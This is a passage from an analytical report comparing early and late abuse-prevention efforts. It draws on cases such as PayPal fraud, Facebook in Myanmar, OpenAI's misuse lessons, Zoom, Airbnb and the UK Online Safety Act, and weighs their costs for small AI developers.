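Once the founders understood the problem, they put every engineer on it. Most of what they tried failed, and Levchin speaks of hundreds of ideas that they built and then found useless. One that worked was to check that a customer owned a bank account by depositing two small random sums and asking the customer to type in the amounts. PayPal also built software called IGOR to look for suspicious links between accounts and payments. Even so, the worst losses came after the founders knew what was happening. Between July and October 2000, thieves with stolen cards cost PayPal $5.7 million,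 almost two-thirds of that year's losses of this kind, and MasterCard later fined the company for its high rate of charge-backs.

The effort became PayPal's main strength. Levchin told the Stanford audience that moving money by email was easy, but judging within moments whether the money belonged to the person sending it was hard. He described PayPal as a security company with an ordinary payments business on top. When PayPal started charging fees in 2000 and then raised them, customers who left in protest came back because they had nowhere else to go.

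Levchin explains this by saying that the criminals, who kept improving as PayPal did, "wiped out" all of its competitors. Thiel told Salon that fraud had closed four rivals: PayMe, PayPlace, PayPro and ExchangePath. In its prospectus, where an exaggeration could have led to a lawsuit, PayPal said only that it believed several competitors had closed or cut back sharply, largely because of this kind of fraud. PayPal was still competing with services owned by eBay, Yahoo!, Citigroup and Western Union.

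Founders sometimes cite PayPal's history as support for waiting, and Levchin partly agrees. He thinks stopping fraud from the first day might have slowed the company's growth, though he says it is hard to tell. PayPal could survive learning late because it had $87.5 million in the bank at the end of March 2000, just before investors stopped funding start-ups. The four companies on Thiel's list failed, so founders cannot hear from them how learning late turned out.

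### Facebook in Myanmar

In Myanmar, people reported abuse to Facebook early and in detail, but the company had almost nobody who could read the reported posts.

Facebook did not plan its success there. The government opened the telephone market in 2013, the price of a SIM card fell from more than $200 to as little as $2, and mobile operators let their customers use Facebook without paying for data. For many people it became the whole internet. Some of them used it to call for violence against Muslims, and above all against the Rohingya, a Muslim minority in a mostly Buddhist country. Reuters' *Why Facebook is losing the war on hate speech in Myanmar* (2018) sets out the warnings the company received:

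- In November 2013 Aela Callan, a documentary filmmaker, met Facebook's vice president for communications and public policy. He introduced her to a project for spreading internet access and to two officials, but to nobody who could deal with the problem, she said.
- During 2014 Matt Schissler, a doctoral student, passed on specific examples, among them a page whose title promised to "genocide all of the Muslims". Facebook removed that page.
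- In July 2014 two men died in riots in Mandalay after a false rumour of rape spread on Facebook and elsewhere. The government began reporting posts to the company. Chris Tun, who advised the government, said that officials had to translate them into English first.
- In March and May 2015 Schissler and David Madden, a technology entrepreneur, each gave a talk about the problem at Facebook's headquarters.

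In 2014 Facebook had one content reviewer who spoke Burmese, a contractor in Dublin. A second started early in 2015, and by the end of that year there were about four. Facebook then had 7.3 million active users in Myanmar, or about 1.8 million per reviewer. Reviewers in Manila also handled posts from Myanmar, but they spoke English, and one recalled answering "I don't know the language". Users had to report posts through an English menu.

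Facebook could still mishandle the reports it did receive. When activists complained about a photograph of an aid worker with a caption calling him a traitor, Facebook replied that the photograph broke no rules. Six weeks and several complaints later, an employee explained that the activists had reported the photograph and not the caption above it. Software was little help because the company's systems had trouble with the way Burmese fonts appear on screen. Facebook's translation tool rendered a call to kill every Muslim in Myanmar as "I shouldn't have a rainbow in Myanmar."

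By June 2018 a Facebook contractor had about 60 people reviewing posts from Myanmar, where the site had 18 million active users. Some 700,000 Rohingya had recently fled a military crackdown, and a United Nations investigator had said that people used Facebook to incite violence against them. Reuters still found more than 1,000 hateful posts, comments and images online, some of them six years old. It is hard to establish how much the posts added to the violence, but Facebook admitted that it had been "too slow to respond".

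Facebook earned $15.9 billion in 2017 and could have hired hundreds of Burmese speakers. A small developer could not, so the case is a poor guide to how much blame it would deserve for the same failure. It better shows what happens when a product reaches a country before the company does. Facebook had no employee in Myanmar, and the mobile operators decided how fast it would grow there. An AI developer such as MiniMax, which has a few hundred employees and sells almost everywhere, can end up in the same position without noticing when a business customer builds an app on its model and launches it in a new market.

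Unlike Facebook in 2014, a developer of language models has a model that can probably read most of the languages its users write in. This makes it much easier to translate a complaint or search for threats in Burmese. It doesn't help if the complaint form exists only in English, or if nobody has the job of answering a local activist's repeated messages.

### What OpenAI expected and what it found

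OpenAI's experience is a useful test of how well a company can predict misuse, because OpenAI thought about misuse earlier than most AI companies and later published what it had got wrong. Its *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) covers the two years after the company began giving developers access to GPT-3 through an API in June 2020.

OpenAI had worried most about influence operations, in which a government or political group secretly spreads propaganda under false names. For Codex, its code-writing model, it also worried about malware. It wrote its rules and built its detection with those dangers in mind. It then caught hundreds of people misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies.

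A company can waste effort on a defence if it predicts misuse wrongly, as OpenAI did with an early limit on text length. It limited how much text its models could produce because people had written long misleading articles by hand in earlier influence operations. When it let a few customers generate longer texts, it found that the limits had little effect on how often people broke the rules. It then thought that short posts drawing attention to misleading material might be the greater risk. OpenAI also admitted that it had been slower to deal with misuse in areas where it had no clear policy.

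OpenAI published no figures, and it could count only the misuse it caught. Careful propagandists are harder to catch than spammers, so the list may make influence operations look rarer than they were. Influence operations certainly appeared later. By October 2026 OpenAI had been publishing reports on malicious uses for two and a half years. The latest, *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations*, covers a Russian and an Iranian operation that used fake journalists and a think tank to spread political messages. OpenAI had correctly predicted this kind of abuse but was wrong about how much of the early abuse it would make up.

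The medical spam should not have surprised anyone who had run an email service. OpenAI based its forecasts on internal and external research into the risks of AI, and someone from an email company's abuse team would probably have given it a different list. A small developer can get such a list almost for free by asking people who have worked on abuse at older companies. The list would have included romance fraud, fake investments and bogus police calls. TechRadar's *OpenAI says it stopped an Asian scam campaign hijacking ChatGPT* reports that criminals in the Cambodian town of Poipet used ChatGPT for all three before OpenAI stopped them in 2026.

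OpenAI's account also partly supports waiting for evidence. The company's first guesses about misuse were poor, and it learned what misuse looked like by letting customers in. But it let in a small group first and kept monitoring what they did, and it would have learned much less without that monitoring. It opened the service to everyone only when it felt able to detect and respond to misuse.

### When the first evidence is an arrest

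Some abuse prompts no complaint from a customer or cardholder. Someone who asks a chatbot for help planning an attack is unlikely to report it, and the victims cannot know about the conversation. Unless the developer finds the conversation on its own, it may first hear about the abuse from the police or a newspaper.

Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that works against terrorists' use of technology, counts public cases in which AI served as an operational assistant in terrorism, violent extremism or mass violence. By July 2026 it had recorded more than 30, according to Deutscher Präventionstag (2026), a German crime-prevention organisation. The cases involved at least 11 AI tools and were linked to more than 70 deaths. These links do not show that AI caused the deaths, and some of the attackers might have carried out their attacks without a chatbot.

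In another respect the count is too low, because arrests and prosecutions trail the conduct by months or years, and many cases never reach a court or a newspaper. The cases known in mid-2026 therefore mostly involve models from 2025 and earlier. Moonshot released its K2.5 and K3 models six months apart. At that pace, a trial will usually concern a model that its developer has already replaced, and a developer that published the weights has no usage records of its own to check in the meantime.

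For abuse of this kind, a company can learn more from testing than from waiting. Tech Against Terrorism also put nearly 2,500 prompts based on real terrorist uses to 27 leading models, and about a third of the responses gave a would-be attacker usable help. Through such tests a developer can find out before release how its model answers these questions, though not how many people ask them.

### Which abuses a company can predict

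The cases suggest that the abuse a new company can foresee by looking at older products is mostly the kind that brings somebody money or sexual gratification. Companies are much worse at predicting how common each kind will be or what method abusers will use.

| Abuse | Could a new company predict it? | How it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Payment fraud and fake accounts | Yes. Somebody warned PayPal's founders | In sign-up records at once, in charge-backs after months |
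| Spam and scams | Yes, from the history of email and auction sites | In an API provider's logs. Victims tend to complain to a bank or the police |
| Sexual images of real people | Yes. Abusers were making them in bulk by 2020 | In an image service's output at once. The person shown may never find out |
| Incitement in a new country | Yes, by people who know the country | Through local users and activists, if somebody can read what they send |
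| Influence operations | Yes, but OpenAI expected them to be a larger share of early misuse | Through investigation, since the operators hide |
| Planning an attack | Yes in kind, but not who will do it or when | In logs if the company searches them, otherwise after an arrest |
| Racist role-play | OpenAI missed it or underestimated it | Only in logs, since everyone taking part is willing |
| Mass disruption of video meetings | Zoom did not foresee it | At once, because the people in the meeting complain |

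Fraud, spam and sexual images are the clearest cases of abuse a company can foresee. A developer whose product can write persuasive messages or make pictures of people should assume that all three will happen, even if it has no reports of them. Victims report these abuses to the developer late or never, so a lack of reports is weak evidence that they aren't happening. A developer that promises to act after the third confirmed fraud, for example, will act months after the third fraud took place.

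A classifier finds only the abuse that its designers thought of. OpenAI, for example, at first aimed its detection at propaganda and malware. To find unexpected abuse, such as racist role-play, a person has to read a random sample of ordinary requests, with customers' names removed if the company has promised privacy. An engineer who spends two hours a week on this will miss most rare abuse but will probably notice anything that has become common.

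## What a late start costs

The harm from starting late depends mostly on how many people use the product before the defence works. That number rises slowly when use is steady, but a few extra months can multiply it many times if use keeps doubling.

### The arithmetic of delay

Take an invented company that has 10,000 users when somebody first abuses its product. Let T be the number of months from that moment until a defence works, which is the signal lag plus the time the company needs to build the defence. Exposure can be counted in user-months, where one user-month is one person using the product for one month. If the number of users doubles every month, the exposure before the defence works is:

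exposure = U₀ × (2^T − 1) / ln 2

U₀ is the number of users at the start, and ln 2 is about 0.693. A company that searches its logs might find the abuse after one month and take two more to build a defence, so T = 3. A company that waits for complaints might not hear of the abuse for six months, about as long as PayPal waited for its first charge-back, and would then need the same two months to build a defence, so T = 8.

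| Growth in users | Exposure if T = 3 | Exposure if T = 8 | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30,000 | 80,000 | 2.7 times |
| Doubling every six months | 36,000 | 132,000 | 3.7 times |
| Doubling every month | 101,000 | 3.7 million | 36 times |

Suppose there is one victim of serious abuse for every 10,000 user-months. The company with steady use has eight victims instead of three because it learned of the abuse late. The company that doubles every month has 368 instead of 10. About half of the 368 are harmed in the last month, so the company could roughly halve the number of victims by finishing its defences one month sooner.

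These figures are only an illustration. Doubling every month for eight months would take this product from 10,000 users to 2.56 million. Few products grow that fast for that long, and a product can lose users, as Moonshot's did. Abuse may not rise in proportion to use. Fraudsters may ignore an obscure product and arrive together once it is well known, which would make the late months even worse than the formula implies.

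Because revenue grows with users, a company can often afford a defence more easily in month eight than in month one. That is a good reason to postpone expensive defences, but the people harmed in the meantime get nothing from the extra revenue.

### Zoom in 2020

Zoom grew faster than the invented company. In an open letter to users in April 2020, its chief executive said daily meeting participants had risen from about 10 million at the end of December to more than 200 million in March. The number doubled roughly every three weeks.

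Until then Zoom had little reason to think its defences inadequate. It sold mainly to businesses, and a handful of people sent in most of the abuse reports. Most reports concerned large sex and drug parties, whose organisers kept reporting each other to try to get rivals thrown off the platform. One customer support specialist handled the reports, and a support manager helped with the harder ones. According to Maxim and colleagues, this was enough to meet users' needs.

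It stopped being enough within weeks. Schoolchildren began breaking into online lessons, and then organised groups shared meeting details on social media so they could burst into strangers' meetings with hateful or illegal material. An early member of the safety staff recalled thinking, "It's just me; I'm it."

People reported abuse to Zoom by email faster than staff could read the reports. Few reports had enough detail to investigate, so analysts had to write back to upset customers, which lengthened each case and the queue. Analysts searched the queue for urgent reports, but the oldest cases, the most insistent customers and people who knew somebody at Zoom tended to get attention first.

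In May, during its 90-day freeze on new features, Zoom made trust and safety a separate team under an experienced lawyer and staffed it with whoever was available, including a programme manager from marketing. More than half of the first members had never done trust and safety work. They had to rebuild the reporting forms, the systems that stored the reports and the screens analysts used to decide on them while the queue of reports grew. Two years later the core team had 27 people, and about 35 specialists in other departments worked with it.

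Zoom could not have justified hiring 60 people in 2019 to handle a few reports. Its chief executive wrote that the company had not foreseen everybody suddenly working, studying and socialising from home. But Zoom could have built a better reporting form without foreseeing this. A form that asked for the meeting's details and put threats to children at the top of the queue would have helped with the kinds of abuse Zoom already faced, and it would have saved the analysts much of the correspondence that later overwhelmed them.

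Zoom also spent years dealing with lawsuits and regulators.

| Who acted | Outcome | Main subject |
|---|---|---|
| Federal Trade Commission | Final order in January 2021, with no payment | Misleading claims about security, and weakened security for some Mac users |
| Users, in a class action | $85 million, with final approval in April 2022 | Disrupted meetings, data sharing and encryption |
| Investors, in a class action | $150 million, with approval in November 2025 | Alleged flaws in the app |
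| Securities and Exchange Commission | Closed in July 2025 without action | Security, privacy and published usage figures |
| Two federal prosecutors' offices | Still investigating in spring 2026 | Dealings with foreign governments, privacy and security |

The $85 million settlement is the only payment with a clear link to disrupted meetings. The Los Angeles Times' *$85-million payment OKd in 'Zoombombing' case that included porn in Bible study* (2022) reports that one incident behind the case was the streaming of pornography into a Bible study class. The settlement also covered complaints about data sharing and encryption, so it overstates the cost of late moderation. The investors' claim, described in Bloomberg Law's *Zoom Judge Approves $150 Million Investors Deal, Cuts Legal Fees* (2025), was about the app itself.

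The FTC order required Zoom to run a comprehensive security programme and check every software update for flaws before release, but did not fine the company. Zoom must also pay for outside assessments every two years for 20 years, according to Kelley Drye's *Zoom Agrees to Settle FTC’s Data Security Charges*.

Zoom could easily afford the two payments, which total $235 million. Its quarterly report shows an operating profit of $310 million for the three months to April 2026 alone. A small developer could not afford them, since the $85 million payment alone would have taken nearly three-quarters of MiniMax's revenue for the first half of 2026.

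### The product Zoom prepared for

Zoom wrote the rules for OnZoom before launching it. The product opened as a public test version on 14 October 2020 (Zoom, 2020) and let paying customers sell tickets to fitness classes, concerts and other events with up to 1,000 people. Anybody could browse its directory of events. Zoom had never hosted public listings before, and the safety team expected people to post things that would embarrass the company.

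Maxim and colleagues describe how they prepared:

1. They wrote down the company's principles and what these meant for the content of events.
2. They collected the rules of similar and older companies in a spreadsheet, along with model policies from civil society groups such as Tech Against Terrorism.
3. They made up listings for borderline events, using OnZoom's real page design, and showed them to the executives. Each executive voted on what to do before anyone was allowed to discuss it.
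4. They repeated the exercise with new examples of the cases that had divided the executives, and then published the rules.

None of these steps needed new software. The mock listings helped because executives were used to ads showing attractive people in yoga classes, and found it hard to imagine the uglier uses until they saw an example. A small developer could do the same in an afternoon by showing its founders a dozen invented requests that its model might receive.

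The launch seems to have gone quietly. Maxim and colleagues, writing in July 2022, mention no crisis on OnZoom. But the product also stayed small. It was still a test version in June 2021, when Zoom was preparing a separate product for large business events. Zoom was still adding features that December (Zoom, 2021), and in April 2024 a user asked on the company's forum how to correct the start time of an event with about 50 people registered.

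The written rules may have had little to do with the quiet launch. Zoom required event hosts to apply and to have a paid account with a US billing address, and it admitted only attendees who joined from the United States. These restrictions are defences too, and probably stronger than a page of rules, because a troll who wants to shock strangers won't usually apply and pay first. They may also have kept OnZoom small. The comparison is therefore weak evidence that early defences prevent abuse, and it doesn't rule out that they slow growth.

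### Airbnb, which started late and prospered

Airbnb is the best evidence that a company can start late and do very well. It opened in 2008 as a website where people rent their homes to strangers. The investor Chris Sacca heard the founders' pitch and privately warned them that somebody would be raped or murdered, according to BNN Bloomberg. He did not invest. The founders at first answered every complaint on their own phones, then hired support staff when they could no longer keep up. Airbnb had no big safety crisis in its first three years and more than 2 million stays.

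In 2011 an Airbnb host in San Francisco came home from a work trip to find that her guests had ransacked her home, burned some of her belongings and broken into a locked closet to steal her passport and her grandmother's jewellery. She wrote about it on her blog, and in a later post said that one of the company's founders had asked her to take the story down because it might hurt an upcoming funding round.

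After a public outcry, Airbnb introduced within weeks many of the safeguards it had not built in three years. CBS News' *Online B&B firm apologizes with $50K guarantee* reprints chief executive Brian Chesky's apology, in which he admitted that "we weren't prepared for the crisis". He promised hosts up to $50,000 for damage by guests, including damage already reported. The customer support team grew from 42 people to 88, with a 24-hour telephone line. A new trust and safety department began to review suspicious activity by hand.

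The late start did Airbnb no visible harm. Its investment round raised $112 million and valued the company at more than $1 billion, and by mid-2021 its shares were worth about $90 billion. Sacca, congratulating the founders, wrote that he had "let the worst case keep me from seeing the likely case". A founder who had hired a large safety team in 2008 might have run out of money before the team found any burglars.

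Airbnb had a small set of safeguards before the crisis, though. In his apology, Chesky said they included secure payments, reviews from past transactions, fraud detection software and private messages through which hosts could screen guests. The company expanded these safeguards afterwards, so its approach was closer to the third answer than to pure waiting.

The ransacked flat was probably not the first serious incident either. *Shooting, Sex Crime and Theft* (Grind and Shifflet, 2019) cites Airbnb's figure that guests or hosts reported a safety problem on 0.05% of trips in the year to July 2019. If the rate had been the same earlier, the first 2 million stays would have produced about 1,000 reports before one became national news.

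Sacca misjudged the investment, but the danger he saw was real. In October 2011, two months after the reforms, a host in Barcelona raped two guests, and former safety staff estimate that Airbnb now handles thousands of allegations of sexual assault a year. According to a confidential document seen by the Bloomberg reporters, the company paid hosts and guests an average of about $50 million a year, including legal settlements and damage to homes. *Airbnb copes with a bad trip on the road to its IPO* (Jenkins, 2019) reports that analysts expected revenue of $4 billion to $5 billion in 2019, so the payouts were roughly 1% of revenue. With payouts that small, Airbnb could keep postponing defences that might slow its growth.

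Airbnb postponed its defences. Employees proposed more than once that the company require government identification from everyone who signed up, and executives refused, partly because the company had found that some users would leave. On Halloween night in 2019, gunmen killed five people at a party in a rented house in Orinda, California. Within a week Brian Chesky, the chief executive, announced that Airbnb would verify every listing. He told Jenkins that some of the changes he announced had been "many, many years away".

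By then there were 7 million listings, and the work was still unfinished in mid-2021. Some defences have to cover everything a company has already let in, so they take more work with every month of growth. An AI developer can ask its first hundred API customers who they are in a few days, but if it starts at the hundred-thousandth, it has to go back through all the others or leave them unchecked.

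### How quickly a late response loses its value

A late defence can also do less good in each case, because some harm spreads by copying. Truong, Kim and colleagues (2025) tried to measure how much delay reduces the benefit in *Audit of takedown delays across social media reveals failure to reduce exposure*. They used a public database in which the European Union requires platforms to record their removals, and selected those from 2024 where the platform's stated reason was illegality. The sample contained more than half a million removals by five platforms, about four-fifths of them by YouTube.

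They compared the date of each post with the date of its removal and fitted a curve, e^(−t/τ), for the share of illegal posts still online after t days. Here τ is the average time to removal, and about 37% of the posts are still online at t = τ. They estimated τ at 6 days for TikTok, 31 for Facebook, 87 for Instagram, 136 for Snapchat and 286 for YouTube. TikTok took about one day on average to remove posts that endangered children, but 54 days for fraud.

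Truong and colleagues then simulated the effects of these delays. Their model has 10,006 accounts, joined by 1.8 million "follows" taken from Twitter data. At each step an account may write a message, pass on one from its feed or do nothing, and it is more likely to pass on messages that are appealing, recent and popular. About one new message in a hundred is illegal. The platform removes each illegal message from all feeds at once, with a fixed probability per step set to produce the chosen average delay. They ran each setting 70 times and compared it with 70 runs without removal.

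| Average time to removal | Effect compared with no removal |
|---|---|
| Under nine hours | 95–100% less illegal content, and as large a fall in the number of people who see it |
| One day | About 60% fewer views and people reached |
| More than 46 days | Almost no effect |

By these estimates, removals on Instagram, Snapchat and YouTube came too late to significantly reduce the amount of illegal content in circulation. Most of the delay seems to come before the platform knows about the post, and a faster takedown team would not shorten that part. Platforms say they typically act within a day of being notified, so Truong and colleagues infer that for much of the remaining time nobody had detected or reported the post.

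The simulation makes the strong assumptions that illegal messages are as attractive as others and that nobody changes their behaviour after a removal. It also leaves out posts that a platform recommends from accounts the user doesn't follow. The real data have gaps too, since platforms report on themselves and label more than 99% of removals as breaches of their own terms, whether or not the content was illegal. The fitted curve understates the longest delays. The database contains only posts that a platform eventually removed, so the averages exclude illegal posts that nobody found.

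An earlier study of real posts suggests that the simulation may overstate the benefit of removing posts after a day. *Understanding the (In)Effectiveness of Content Moderation* (Goldstein, Edelson and colleagues, 2023) followed the Facebook pages of 2,551 American news publishers around the attack on the US Capitol in January 2021. Posts got 90% of their likes, shares and comments within 30 hours. In the weeks before the attack, the posts that disappeared were up for a median of 21 hours, and their disappearance prevented an estimated 21% or so of the engagement they would otherwise have had.

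The two results are hard to compare exactly because Truong and colleagues count views across a whole network, while Goldstein and colleagues count reactions to particular posts and can't tell whether Facebook or the publisher deleted them. Both still imply that a platform has hours to act on a post that spreads quickly, and that removing it after a few weeks does very little.

An AI developer usually has even less control than these platforms, because it doesn't host what people make with its model. If somebody uses an image service to make a fake nude of a classmate and posts it elsewhere, the developer can close the account but cannot remove the picture, so a defence against this kind of abuse needs to work before the image leaves the server. A late defence is more useful against a fraudster who needs the model every day to write to new victims, because closing the account after three months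 still protects everybody the fraudster would have written to later.

### Why the famous cases can mislead

Zoom and Airbnb are well documented because something went wrong. Reporters have little reason to cover a company that waited and never had a serious problem, or one that spent too much on early defences and closed before anyone had heard of it. The famous cases alone are therefore a poor guide to how risky it is to wait.

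Counting only scandals can mislead badly, as an invented example shows. Of 2,000 start-ups, 1,000 wait and 1,000 build defences early. Ten of those that wait have a scandal, compared with two of those that build early, but the cost of the defences bankrupts 30 of the early builders. A reporter who collects scandals finds that ten of the twelve companies involved had waited, and concludes that waiting is reckless. Somebody with records of all 2,000 would see that building early prevented eight scandals and bankrupted 30 companies. Whether that was worthwhile would depend on how much harm the eight scandals would have done to their victims.

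Maxim and colleagues write that trust and safety teams "are most often born in a crisis", and that executives rarely seem to plan one beforehand. If nearly all companies wait, nearly all scandals will happen to companies that waited, even if waiting made no difference. Nearly all the successes will also be companies that waited, so Airbnb's rise isn't strong evidence for waiting.

Some of the missing evidence would count against waiting, because start-ups that fail early from abuse are as obscure as those that run out of money. Fraud reportedly put four of PayPal's rivals out of business. Companies can also hide harm. Former insiders say that until 2017 every Airbnb payout agreement barred the recipient from talking about what had happened. After an intruder raped a woman in a New York rental on New Year's Day 2016, she received $7 million, and the story went unreported for more than five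 years. Some companies that appear to have waited safely may have had victims who could not speak or who never found out they had been harmed.

Famous cases are therefore useful for learning how abuse develops and how much it can cost, but not for estimating how often it happens. A founder needs to know both the cost and the likelihood to compare a late start with an early defence. Suppose that a late start would cost $5 million if a scandal came, and an early defence costs $200,000. Counting only the company's own money, the defence pays for itself if it lowers the chance of a scandal by more than four percentage points. Zoom and Airbnb can help the founder estimate the cost of a scandal, but not how much the defence would lower the chance of one.

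Comparing two products from the same company rules out some explanations for their different outcomes. Zoom's meetings and OnZoom had the same executives, brand and lawyers, so none of these can explain why meetings had a crisis and OnZoom didn't. Versions of the Stable Diffusion image model allow a similar comparison, because the developer filtered the training data more strictly for some than for others.

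The two products still differ in important ways. OnZoom was smaller than Zoom's meetings and harder to get into. It also launched after the company had a safety team and several months of difficult experience, so its rules were proactive for OnZoom but followed a crisis at Zoom. Companies also don't choose at random which products to prepare for. They may prepare for the ones they expect to cause trouble, which would make early defences look less useful than they are, or for the ones that are easy to control, which would make them look more useful. Finally, Zoom became a case study because it had a crisis, and comparing two of its products doesn't correct for that.

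A company can run a better test itself. For three months, it could ask a randomly chosen half of its new customers for a payment card, then compare the number of abusive accounts in each half. This would work well for abuse as common as the fake sign-ups at PayPal.

A trial that requires a card from only half of users would work badly for rare and severe abuse. With 10,000 users in each half for three months, and one serious case per 10,000 user-months, the company should expect three cases in the half without the requirement. If the requirement prevented half of such cases, the company should expect one or two in the other half. That difference is too small to distinguish from chance. A small company that wants its own figures to prove that it needs a defence against rare abuse will have to grow much larger without that defence first.

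## What an early start costs a small company

Building defences early takes a small company's money and staff time, and it drives away some honest customers. The money is the easiest to measure, although the best-known figures for start-ups come from a lobby group.

### What start-ups said they spent

Engine's 2021 survey, the source of much of the founders' case for waiting, also covered what they paid for moderation. The start-ups were two to seven years old and earned less than $100,000 a year. All but one had publicly announced $50,000 or less in outside funding. For comparison, Engine also asked medium-sized services with 100 to 5,000 employees and between almost a million and nearly half a billion monthly users.

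| | Start-ups | Medium-sized services |
|---|---|---|
| Cost per user | A few dollars to over $150 | A few cents to a few dollars |
| Building their own tools | $40,000 to $1 million over the company's life | $500,000 to $30 million |
| Maintaining those tools | Up to $50,000 a year | Under $250,000 to $5 million a year |
| Licensing tools | Up to $10,000 a year, plus up to $10,000 to install them | Under $250,000 to $5 million a year, plus usually less than $50,000 to install them |
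| People | Nobody full time, and up to $10,000 a year for training | Up to 250 moderators, usually for $1 million to $5 million a year |

Small companies pay more per user mainly because many costs are fixed. A $10,000 licence costs $10 per user for a company with 1,000 users and one cent per user for a company with a million. Small AI developers have few staff but often have many users, so their cost per user should be closer to the right-hand column.

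The highest start-up figures are hard to believe. A company that earns less than $100,000 a year and has raised about as much could not have spent $1 million on tools, unless it counted its founders' unpaid hours or had money it never announced. A cost of $150 per user comes to $150,000 at 1,000 users, more than any of these companies earned in a year. The sample also seems to have been small, so one unusual company could have set the top of each range.

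Most of the start-ups used no moderation technology, so the typical company probably spent far less than the top of the range. But even modest sums matter to companies this small. Tummarello told Congress that the average start-up at the seed stage (its first serious round of investment) has about $55,000 a month to cover all its expenses. Licensing and installing a tool at the top prices would use more than a third of one month's budget.

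### The forums that closed before the rules began

The UK's Online Safety Act requires small sites to prepare for harm they have never seen. It covers more than 100,000 services where users can interact, including hobby forums run by volunteers. Ofcom, the regulator, explains in *Protecting people from illegal harms online* (2024) that small size doesn't make a service safe. Terrorists, for example, often use large services for propaganda and small ones for recruitment, planning and fundraising.

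Ofcom put the cost of complying for small sites at between negligible and a few thousand pounds. It published its main rules on 16 December 2024. The same day, the operator of LFGSS, a London cycling forum, announced plans to close it and about 300 other forums. Together they had 275,000 monthly users. They were to close on 16 March 2025, the day before Ofcom could start enforcing the rules.

The operator already moderated these forums and had done similar work for 28 years. The operator's main worry in the announcement, *Lfgss shutting down 16th March 2025*, was personal liability. People the operator had moderated had retaliated with fake copyright notices, stalking and death threats, and the operator expected them to use the Act to retaliate too. Lawyers could help with compliance but would not remove this risk.

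The maximum fine under the UK's Online Safety Act is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater. But according to Linklaters' *The first (proper) year of the UK’s Online Safety Act #1*, Ofcom focused in 2025 on services it suspected of doing almost nothing to comply, and most of its fines were in the tens of thousands of pounds. Ofcom says it isn't setting out to penalise small, low-risk services that try to comply in good faith. It expects four basic measures from them: clear terms, a complaints tool, a way to take illegal material down quickly, and a named person responsible for compliance. An API provider might choose to adopt a similar set of low-cost measures anyway.

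Understanding the duties under the Online Safety Act took more effort than carrying them out. Sam Gilbert, a critic of the campaign to repeal the Act, tried Ofcom's process himself. In *Should the government repeal the Online Safety Act?* (Gilbert, 2025), he describes links that led him in circles, 84 pages of guidance and a 33-page form. He sympathised with volunteers who gave up, but he thought Ofcom was extremely unlikely to act against a harmless hamster forum.

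Many of the feared closures never happened or didn't last. By September 2025 the technology lawyer Neil Brown had counted 22 forums that had shut down. LFGSS was back online, as was the Hamster Forum after a two-month closure. The Philosophy Forum stayed open by moving to different software, as its administrator explains in *Keeping an Independent Discussion Forum Alive Under the UK Online Safety Act*.

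The fate of the other 300 or so forums is less clear. According to *British Chat Forums Shutter To Avoid New Internet Policing Law*, a reposted news story, their operator, Dee Kitchen, said they were all deleted on 16 March. Counts of closures can understate such losses, since Archive Team's *UK Online Safety Act 2023* lists LFGSS and the few hundred communities on the same software as a single entry. They also miss sites that stayed open with fewer features, such as a forum for the Ada programming language that announced it would switch off private messages and approve images before they appeared.

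For its *Online Safety Business Survey* (2026), Ofcom questioned employees of 125 services of all sizes between February and April 2026. Among services that had made changes because of the Online Safety Act, about a third rated the costs high or very high, where "very high" meant a threat to the organisation's survival. Between 20% and 29%, depending on the type of cost, rated them low or very low. One company had to rely more on other firms' platforms, and paid $30,000 to $50,000 to connect to them and then $5,000 to $10,000 a month. Another moved its user forum to Facebook because it couldn't afford the extra moderation. The sample isn't representative, and it excludes companies that had closed.

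Smith (2026), in *Can the Online Safety Act be fixed?*, still lists the chilling effect on small, low-risk forums among critics' main complaints, while the Act's supporters complain that Ofcom is too slow and cautious. A company that chooses its own defences avoids much of this burden because it can decide what they must achieve and drop any that don't work.

### Honest users who leave or get blocked

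Friction is the effort a defence adds for everyone, including people with no bad intentions. Horta Ribeiro, Cheng and West (2022), in *Post Approvals in Online Communities*, measured it on Facebook, where group leaders can require their approval for each post before other members see it.

The study followed 233,402 groups between March and July 2021. Of these, 8,767 turned approval on and changed no other moderation setting. To estimate the effect of approval, the researchers paired these groups with others that had changed nothing but had similar activity and moderation over the four weeks before the switch and on the day of the switch. They dropped the 16% of switching groups that had no good match, and compared the rest with their pairs for another four weeks.

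| Average per group | Before approval | Four weeks after |
|---|---|---|
| Posts published per day | About 80 | About 30 |
| Comments per day | 402 | 233 |
| Comments per post | 7.6 | 13.4 |
| Share of posts that members reported | 0.75% | 0.10% |

Members still submitted about 58 posts a day at the end of the four weeks. So a little over 20 of the 50 or so missing posts were never written, and leaders held back the rest. In the paired groups without approval, the number of posts didn't fall, and the share that members reported fell only from 0.78% to 0.60%.

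By these figures, a group with 80 posts a day would have had about half a reported post a day without approval, and approval removed nearly all of that. The group lost roughly 100 posts for each reported post it avoided. Many of the lost posts were no doubt spam or repetition, and members don't report everything that breaks the rules, so the group lost fewer than 100 worthwhile posts for each rule-breaking post it avoided. The posts that did appear also got more attention. But losing more than half its use would matter to a company whose revenue depends on how much people use its product.

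Horta Ribeiro and colleagues can't say whether post approval mainly discouraged bad posts or all posts, or whether the pattern lasted beyond a month. The groups also chose to turn approval on themselves, usually after a sudden rise in reports and deletions, and some of that trouble might have passed anyway. Most of these groups therefore adopted the defence in response to trouble, even though it stops posts before anyone sees them.

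After groups switched to approval, their leaders spent no more time in the group on average, but the share of that time spent on moderation tools rose from about 25% to 45%. Groups that switched also tended to appoint more leaders. In the largest quarter of groups, those with more than about 24,000 members, each leader spent more time overall, while leaders of small groups spent less. An API provider could similarly approve its first hundred business customers by hand, but this would become expensive as the provider grew.

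Wrongful blocks harm an API provider more than a forum. A forum member who loses one post can write another. If a provider wrongly closes the account of a company that has built its product on the model, that company's customers lose the service too, and the company will probably move to a rival.

An early defence can also target the wrong abuse, as OpenAI's limits on text length did. Some people Ofcom interviewed thought the Act was designed for social media and didn't always fit their own services. Starting with light rules, as the Zoom team advised, reduces the effort wasted on such mistakes.

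### What shared tools cost in 2026

The start-ups in Engine's 2021 survey that used moderation software had built it themselves or licensed it. By 2026 a small company could download a free classifier and adapt it to its own rules. Mistral's *Introducing Shieldstral* (2026) describes one that screens text and images. It has three billion parameters and fits on a single graphics processor with 16 GB of memory. Its Apache 2.0 licence allows free commercial use.

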